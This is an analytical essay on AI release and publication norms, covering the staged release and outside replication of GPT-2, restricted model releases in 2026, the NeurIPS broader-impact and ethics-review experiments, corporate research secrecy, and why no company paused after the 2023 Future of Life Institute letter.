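Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University were not persuaded. In late August, shortly after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, they released a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as the original on most tests. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000. The two were master's students who had never built a language model, and they argued that if they could do it, many others could too. They adapted the published code for Grover, which made the job easier, although Grover's team was itself holding back its largest models. They had also tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team about technical details, without success.

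OpenAI published its own full version on 5 November (Synced, 2019), about ten weeks after the Brown copy. Withholding it for those weeks can have protected very little. For people who could not train their own model, the policy delayed access by about three months at 355 million parameters and about six months at the two larger sizes. An organisation with $50,000 and a few competent engineers was delayed only by the time it took to train its own, perhaps two or three months.

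Six months is close to the length of the biologists' moratorium in 1974, but the biologists had stopped doing experiments, while OpenAI was withholding a model it had already trained. Others went further in the meantime, and Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters that summer. The biologists could also refuse to send one another plasmids. The scarce resource in 2019 was computing power, and Google gave it to both student projects without taking a position on whether they should publish.

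### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many researchers disliked the policy from the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute and had adopted staged release there, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The announcement certainly made OpenAI better known, but there is some evidence that publicity was not the motive. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter, written nearly a year earlier, that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It also kept up the research partnerships for months after the headlines had faded, which a company interested only in headlines would have had little reason to do.

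The complaint about open science is stronger. Cohen argued that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to prevent copying, because large language models are the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI's findings partly support this, since detectors became more accurate when researchers trained them on text from larger models. But researchers could get such text without the full model, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each of the four sizes, including the two it was withholding. However, until the Brown copy appeared, only OpenAI's chosen partners could fine-tune the full model and test whether text from the altered versions escaped detection.

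Some critics were less certain than the tone of the debate suggests. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it, and he agreed that judging the risk of misuse requires people from several disciplines.

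OpenAI's defenders mostly conceded that GPT-2 was not very dangerous and argued that this made it a good model to practise on. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good here because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* went further, describing attention to misuse as the only sustainable path for AI research.

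The staged release served as a rehearsal, and its immediate drawbacks were small. OpenAI delayed some academic credit, and outside researchers waited a few months for a model they could partly study in the meantime. But a precaution against a danger that does not appear can make the next warning less believable. Five years later, Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in an essay that forecasts of AI risk may well come true eventually, but that people have "a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses such forecasts to justify policy, but he still supported the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor what AI models can do and how they spread.

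Any protection that remained from the staged release has since disappeared as training has become cheaper. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, according to an estimate reproduced in Willison (2026), while training a model that scores better now costs about $73 and takes three hours.

### From withholding models to selling access

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI never published its weights, as it had for GPT-2. Instead, customers sent their text to OpenAI's computers and paid for the reply. This arrangement, in which people use a model through a controlled service without possessing it, is called structured access. OpenAI could turn down applicants, watch for misuse and close accounts, none of which is possible once someone has downloaded the weights.

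This arrangement was much harder for outsiders to undo by copying the model. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had co-founded, published its first sizeable model in 2021, but it had only 2.7 billion parameters. The first freely downloadable model as large as GPT-3 was BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in July 2022. Outsiders needed about two years to match GPT-3 in size, compared with about six months for GPT-2, mainly because the computing cost so much more.

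Theft and leaks spread models faster than other groups could rebuild them. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, observed that proper research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly online. That July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, as open weights and permitted most commercial uses.

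An open release cannot be withdrawn, so the effect of withholding a model depends on what other developers publish. A company that restricts its model still denies people any advantage it has over the best model they can download. When that advantage is small, the restriction achieves little, as OpenAI found in the autumn of 2019.

Structured access also raised the question of who should choose the early users. A company that picks its own testers can drop them if they publish something embarrassing, and testers know this. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report led by Stanford researchers, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not depend on the company's goodwill. In 2026 the US government took over part of that job, more for national security than for independent research.

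### Who set the limits in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, and voluntarily restricted access to it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model's capabilities but did not put the model on sale, something the company had never done before. Instead, it gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members were to use the model to find and repair flaws. The company later added about 150 organisations.

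This was a better use of a delay than OpenAI had in 2019, because software companies can fix flaws before attackers learn of them and count how many they have fixed. There was no comparable way to protect readers from fake news.

In June Anthropic released one model as two products. It sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners first, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. OpenAI had staged GPT-2 by model size, whereas Anthropic varied the safeguards and the customers. Within days, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from both products, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 was unavailable until Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.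 Anthropic then offered a successor, Mythos 5.1, only to a small number of vetted organisations.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners before any wider release, the first such advance request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios relied on one unnamed source, but OpenAI confirmed the main point in a statement that Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes, saying it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". About 20 companies got access on 26 June, all with government approval, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported.

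OpenAI made clear that it would have preferred to release GPT-5.6 differently. During the restricted stage, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the broad release followed on 9 July. The restricted stage had lasted 13 days.

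| Model in 2026 | Who could use it | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5, at launch | Vetted partners | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5, after the June order | At first no customers, then a set of US organisations | US government, by order |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July | About 20 approved companies | US government, by request |
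| Claude Mythos 5.1 | A small set of vetted organisations | Apparently Anthropic |

Only the limits that Anthropic chose count as self-governance. The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify, because the government made a request rather than giving an order. But OpenAI had just seen what the Commerce Department did to its main competitor, so treating the request as optional would have been rash.

### Why the practice lasted

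A company can stage a release without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI did not have to persuade Google or Nvidia to join it in 2019, and Anthropic did not have to wait for OpenAI in 2026. Rivals may win some customers in the meantime, but the company keeps its model and can sell it whenever it likes. Rules about what to leave out of papers, by contrast, need thousands of authors to follow them while competing for credit.

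Staged release also came to suit the way AI companies earn money. OpenAI did not sell access to GPT-2, so it earned nothing by withholding the model. From GPT-3 onwards, the company had a commercial reason to keep its weights private even if it saw no danger in publishing them, because customers who can download a model do not have to pay its developer for each use. Anthropic, for example, charged $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sent to Fable 5 and $50 per million that the model generated. When a company has both safety and commercial reasons to keep weights private, an outsider cannot tell which was decisive.

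Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos Preview widely is better evidence of restraint, because paying customers would surely have wanted it. But Anthropic may have given up less than it seemed to. When it launched Fable 5, it said that it lacked the capacity to keep the model in its ordinary subscriptions beyond a short trial, so it might also have struggled to serve many more Mythos users.

No outside body enforced the GPT-2 policy. If OpenAI had published everything in March 2019, it would have suffered some embarrassment and some critics would have congratulated it. Staged release, in any form, also does not limit what a company trains or how it uses a model internally before customers see it. OpenAI did not propose to control the underlying research, writing in its first announcement that nobody could do so "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

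## Did AI researchers adopt norms about what not to publish?

Between 2018 and 2021, a small group of researchers tried to establish a publication norm in AI, a shared expectation about which results, code or models authors should withhold, delay or submit to review first. The field never adopted one. For one year, a leading conference required authors to write about the harm their work might do, but not to withhold the work, and then it replaced the requirement with a checklist. Companies later began to withhold a great deal, but largely to stay ahead of their competitors.

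### The case for holding back

Machine-learning researchers expected one another to share their advances freely, preferably with code and data. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere, was an early challenge to this expectation. Crootof, a law professor and one of the 26, developed the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), which counted the report among the few sets of guidelines acknowledging that limited publication is sometimes better.

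Crootof noted that researchers can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. Applied strictly, this reasoning would stop almost all publication, so Crootof wanted agreed criteria: who might suffer, how badly, how soon, whether anyone could repair the damage, and what society would lose if the work stayed private. Crootof left open who should apply these criteria but suggested that funders could make grants depend on a risk assessment, much as NIH had done with the biologists.

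*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses the example of voice cloning to look more closely at how a paper leads to harm. A fraudster has to learn that the technique exists, believe that it will pay, and find someone who can get it working. The fraud then has to earn enough to be worth continuing. Authors have the most influence over how hard the technique is to get working. A skilled engineer can use a paper that only describes a method, but anyone can use a free website. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an "access ratchet" because wider access is so hard to reverse.

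Authors therefore have more than two options. They can choose what to release (an idea, code, data, or a trained model), when to release it, and to whom. Some had already done so. The creators of Face2Face, a program that alters a person's expression in live video, kept their code private. The voice-cloning company Lyrebird required users to read particular phrases aloud to make it harder to copy someone else's voice.

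Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledged obstacles to limiting publication. Two papers that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Progress often comes in steps so small that no single one looks like the place to stop, and anyone who ignores an agreement to hold back gains an advantage over those who keep it.

### Models from computer security and biology

Advocates of publication norms looked to fields that already had procedures for dangerous information. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes, a practice called coordinated disclosure. OpenAI used similar language when it called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics also made the comparison with computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied GPT-2, objected that security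 researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

One model from biology was outside review of "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work that others could use to cause harm. The United States created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the board has advised on whether particular papers should be published in full. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, thought the AI field should consider something similar. But its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) also noted that the board covers only one country and that the board's power is uncertain. In a dispute over bird-flu research, the board recommended removing parts of a paper but changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the scientists would have complied.

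The Partnership made six recommendations. It said researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and should routinely discuss those consequences. It advised heads of laboratories to review risks early and praise staff who point them out. It advised conferences and journals to judge how seriously authors had considered the consequences, and to set up a separate expert review for papers that seemed dangerous.

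Only the last of these recommendations could have stopped anything from being published. Even then, the Partnership preferred to find some way to publish, for example by removing details or giving the code only to vetted people. In the other five, it asked authors and institutions to think and talk more, and in the first it asked authors to disclose more than they already did.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

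*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is the most careful treatment of the security question. It examines whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people who would misuse it or people who would guard against misuse.

A paper is of little use to attackers who would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from other attackers, or to those who cannot understand or apply it. Publication therefore most helps attackers who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Releasing code is most useful to less skilled attackers, and releasing trained weights is most useful to those who cannot afford the computing needed to train a model.

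Defenders benefit only if they did not already know about the threat, enough of them work on a remedy, a remedy exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also find such flaws fairly easily on their own, so keeping them secret protects users less. Flaws in locks can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

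Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI often resembles the locks more than the software, because AI systems can take a person's place in social life. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on telephone calls could mean surveillance and false alarms. The defenders are also often large technology companies whose own AI researchers would probably have made the discovery anyway, so they learn less from the paper.

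They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They do not conclude that authors should withhold the work in all those cases, because security is the only benefit of publication they consider.

The argument applies well to fake voices and fake news, but not to AI models that find software flaws, such as Claude Mythos Preview, because coordinated disclosure still works for those flaws.

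Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to take. That is the right question for someone drafting a norm. A more serious difficulty is that it gives less guidance to an author in a field without one, who may give up the credit for a discovery and prevent nothing if a rival publishes it a month later.

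### The case for openness

To check a result, researchers need to see the methods behind it and repeat the work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a code-submission policy and a reproducibility checklist in 2019. The field was pressing researchers to disclose more while others were asking them to consider disclosing less.

Restricting publication also concentrates power. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned that a few research groups could come to control how AI develops, and Crootof agreed that closed publication favours large institutions over small ones. Shevlane and Dafoe conceded that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold the laboratories to account.

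Some researchers regarded openness as the best defence against misuse. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. His own team later published a similar model in full, saying that such models carried dangers and that researchers needed access to guard against them. One can hold each of these views in good faith, but together they would justify publishing any model, whether safe or dangerous.

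### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020, NeurIPS tried a milder measure, requiring every submitted paper to include a section on the work's "broader impact", meaning its possible good and bad consequences for society. The section did not count towards the page limit. Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that it was not applicable.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. Researchers effectively opted out in 185 papers, about 10%. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. In the other three-quarters of theory papers, researchers wrote a statement even though the organisers had told them they didn't have to, which suggests some willingness.

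The statements leaned towards positive effects. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement, though they call this measure crude. Authors wrote most about privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements used it. Some authors must have discussed misuse in other words, but the danger that had prompted the campaign for publication norms was evidently not most authors' first concern.

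A few authors took the task very seriously. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won one of the conference's best-paper awards, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, with detailed sections on misuse, fairness and energy use. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), a survey of authors by Abuhamad and Rheault, found that just under half of respondents had spent less than an hour on their statement. Of those who had submitted a paper, more than 75% believed that reviewers ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Ashurst and colleagues attributed much of the statements' weakness to incentives, since authors had to write a statement but did not have to write a good one.

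The organisers had said they would not reject a paper for its impact statement alone, but they could reject one for ethical problems in the research. According to their account, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), technical reviewers flagged papers that worried them, and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed those that were otherwise strong. The conference rejected four papers for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing risks more clearly. The blogger, a computer scientist, could not say what criteria the organisers had applied and worried about the fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting work because one dislikes its conclusions.

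In 2021 new organisers dropped the compulsory section. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors instead answered a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and research ethics, including whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. They could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection. Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine, so it competed for space with the research.

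Ethics review continued on a larger scale, with every flagged paper now eligible whether or not it was likely to get in.

| | 2020 | 2021, main track |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | Over 9,400 | 9,122 |
| Papers that received an ethics review | 13 | 250 |
| Accepted on ethical conditions | 7 | 8 |
| Rejected on ethical grounds | 4 | 1 |

The 2021 ethics review led to only one rejection as a matter of deliberate policy. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". It also shows that the field was far from agreeing on what counts as a problem. In a separate experiment, the conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. About a quarter of the time, two ethics reviewers who read the same flagged paper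 disagreed on whether it raised any ethical issue. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on generating faces and voices that no reviewer had flagged.

The conference had some influence over companies, because about 39% of the accepted papers in 2020 had at least one author from industry. But a rejected author, despite losing prestige, can still post the paper online the same day. The conference also did not require anyone to leave anything out. It came closest in 2021, when ethics reviewers objected to authors who had published attacks on working AI systems without first warning the people responsible for them. Giving such warnings was already a long-standing rule in computer security.

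### What companies began to withhold

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the hardware, the amount of computing and the training method, and cited competition and safety as reasons. Two years earlier, the Partnership on AI had asked researchers to report the computing they used, partly because the figure indicates how hard it would be for a malicious group to build the same system, though a competitor can use it to make the same estimate.

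Google DeepMind followed less publicly. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the scientists: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers had published the transformer design in 2017. OpenAI built GPT-2 and ChatGPT on it, and nearly all current language models use it.

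The motive here seems to have been mainly commercial. Former staff said the aim was to protect Google's position in a competitive market. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding unfavorable results about Google's own models would not obviously prevent any misuse.

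Anthropic's redactions in 2026 are harder to judge. In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. The company had let METR see internal data, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. An advocate of publication norms might well have recommended the redactions, but they also protected Anthropic's lead.

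### Restraint on development, or only on scrutiny

Crootof had foreseen that companies might use safety as a pretext for commercial secrecy, and the Partnership on AI agreed that outsiders would struggle to tell safety motives from commercial ones. Crootof proposed that a company withholding its methods should disclose what its system can do and explain why it is keeping the rest private, so that others can judge whether its reasons are credible. OpenAI partly met this standard with GPT-4 by publishing test results and a long account of the model's risks. DeepMind did not meet it when it withheld unflattering results.

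Like staged release, keeping methods secret doesn't limit what a company itself can build or use, so secrecy can restrain development only by slowing other people down.

Secrecy probably slows some competitors. On Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, though, it most hurts those who could apply a finding but not make it themselves, and in AI that describes universities and small companies better than the main rivals of OpenAI or Google. A well-funded competitor may need only a few months to find the same result. Nobody seems to have measured the delay, and doing so would be hard because the companies that know how often they rediscover one another's secrets have no reason to disclose it. The loss of scrutiny is easier to establish. Outsiders cannot repeat a model's training without knowing its data and method, and customers cannot take account of weaknesses they never hear about.

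Giving an outside assessor access to the evidence can reduce this loss without publishing everything. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that the public could not when it reviewed part of a February 2026 Anthropic risk report, and it also received a private document with results from the company's internal monitoring. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a separate study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Readers of the November assessment had no such assurance. They had to take METR's word for what the most important evidence contained, but they knew that it existed and that METR had read it. When DeepMind decides not to publish a paper, outsiders usually do not know that the paper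 exists.

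## Why did no company pause after the 2023 open letter?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training the largest models for at least six months. This would have limited what companies built, not only what they released or published. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no company announced a pause. OpenAI did leave a gap before training its next major model, but it had apparently already planned to do so.

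### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public about a week later. It called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange one quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. Under these terms, companies could keep selling and improving existing products and training smaller models.

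FLI also proposed that companies and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit compliance. Developers would meanwhile help policymakers set up new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, establish liability for harm caused by AI and fund safety research.

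OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing used for new models. FLI quoted the passage and added, "That point is now."

The precedents listed in the letter were human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. When people asked whether anyone had really done something like this before, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied, "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference", in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Its short account credits the conference with prohibiting some experiments and opening the way to rapid progress in biotechnology, but omits the funding condition that made the rules binding.

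### Who signed, and who did not

FLI had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple. Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, signed as head of the start-up Conjecture. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and three DeepMind researchers also signed. FLI's staff had written the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Some names were false because the letter leaked before FLI was ready to check them.

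The heads of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta did not sign the letter, although two of them, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, had signed the Asilomar principles. Anthropic's spokesperson said it was helpful that people were beginning to debate approaches to safety, according to *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). OpenAI and Google had not commented when the article appeared.

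Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, was starting a competitor. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that he had registered the company in Nevada on 9 March, with himself as sole director. The filing surfaced in mid-April. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023) added that he had bought thousands of expensive processors. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was also a major donor to FLI.

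Musk may have been sincere, since he had warned about AI for years. But his new company had no model close to GPT-4, so it would have lost nothing from a pause at that level. The same was true of Mostaque's and Leahy's companies.

### What the companies did between March and September

| Month in 2023 | Main releases and announcements |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude; Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public; Musk registered X.AI |
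| April | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5; Google merged its two main AI groups into Google DeepMind |
| May | Google released PaLM 2 and said that it was training a successor, Gemini; Anthropic enabled Claude to read much longer documents |
| June | OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 |
| July | Anthropic released Claude 2; Meta released Llama 2 as open weights; Musk introduced his company publicly as xAI |
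| August | Meta released Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for programming; OpenAI began selling ChatGPT to large businesses |
| September | OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would accept images and speech |

The industry was clearly active, but most of these events would have been compatible with the pause. FLI had asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, and PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 all fell short of GPT-4 on most tests. xAI trained its first prototype after the company launched in July, and that model was much weaker than GPT-4.

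Gemini is the clearest case of a training run that a pause covering "all key actors" would have had to stop. Google was training it in May 2023, and when it announced the finished model in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

OpenAI may have done roughly what FLI wanted. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April, Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time", he said, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* records that he repeated this under oath to a US Senate committee in May and said that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months. If this was true, OpenAI would not train GPT-5 before November, by which time the requested pause could have ended.

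Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 when the letter appeared, but the evidence suggests that the company had not given up any planned work. GPT-4 had come nearly three years after GPT-3, so a gap of several months was normal. Altman also had a technical reason to wait. According to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023), he thought that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways.

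Altman did not credit the letter with any of this. He complained that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had ignored, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. The criticism was fair, because the letter asked for a pause only on bigger training runs, but Altman was also admitting that OpenAI was still making its systems more capable.

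He mentioned one other delay, of about six months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. But that delay ended before the letter appeared, and it postponed a release rather than a training run.

Outsiders could not check any of these statements. Altman's assurance also applied only to GPT-5, and OpenAI decides which of its models gets that name, so it could have trained something stronger than GPT-4 under another name without contradicting him. There is no evidence that it did, but a verifiable pause would have ruled out the possibility.

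### What the request left open

Even a chief executive who wanted to comply with the letter would have struggled to know what it required. Kahn noted at once that FLI had not defined a model's power, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, made the same complaint to Reuters. FLI replied that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. But it named no figure. The obvious choice was the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, but OpenAI kept that secret, so Google could not tell how close it was to the threshold. The biologists' colleagues, by contrast, could tell whether an experiment was forbidden from its ingredients.

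FLI asked for a verifiable pause but did not say who would verify it or how. To catch a secret training run, an inspector would need to know who was using large numbers of specialised chips and for how long. FLI wanted governments to develop this kind of tracking during the pause, so it would have arrived late, if at all. FLI also did not say which governments should act if companies did not pause, under what powers, or after how many weeks.

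The letter set goals for the six months, but no company had accepted them. FLI set no date for talks on the safety protocols and invited nobody to chair them. It acknowledged in its answers to critics that the wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Since the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, a company that stopped in April could not have known when it might start again or who would decide. The signers of 1974, by contrast, had tied their moratorium to a meeting early the next year.

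The most important difference was who signed. The 11 people who signed in 1974 included some who had invented the method and could stop the work by not doing it. Those who signed in 2023 were mostly professors, authors and executives of companies that did not train such models, and they were asking other people to stop. The three DeepMind researchers who signed worked at a frontier AI company but did not run it.

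FLI had one advantage over the biologists in that it was addressing what it called "a very small pool of actors", since only a handful of companies could afford to train a model larger than GPT-4. FLI believed that these companies would have liked a pause but feared losing ground to one another, and that a joint public commitment would have removed the pressure. However, FLI offered no way for one company to stop first without trusting the others to follow.

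### Why experts signed a request they expected to fail

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, asked signatories what they had hoped for. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one.

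Several signatories disagreed with the text, and another had not read all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but signed because the famous names gave the letter a chance of reaching the public.

Most of them wanted AI development to slow down and wanted someone to notice that experts were worried. Some wanted to give developers an excuse for caution. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought that the letter gave companies "some cover" and guessed that they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know. Others were addressing governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.

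The sample is small, and people who agree to discuss a letter may have thought about it more than the average signatory. The timing is a larger problem, because most of the interviews took place in late April and early May. The companies had visibly carried on for weeks by then, which made it easier for signatories to say they had never expected a pause. But people rarely claim after the fact to have disagreed with almost every line of something they signed, so the doubts were probably real at the time.

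If so, the vagueness of the request is less puzzling. A precise threshold, a named inspector and a date for resuming would have mattered much more to a company deciding whether to stop than to people who wanted attention, and each extra detail would have given some of those people a reason not to sign. James Koppel, a signatory who feared human extinction from AI, described the aim as getting "as many people on board as possible with some common ground".

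### Objections to a pause

Some of the fiercest critics were researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first footnote begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four replied that they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking AI-generated media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They believed the harms were already happening and came from the people and corporations that deployed these systems. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Arvind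 Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain.

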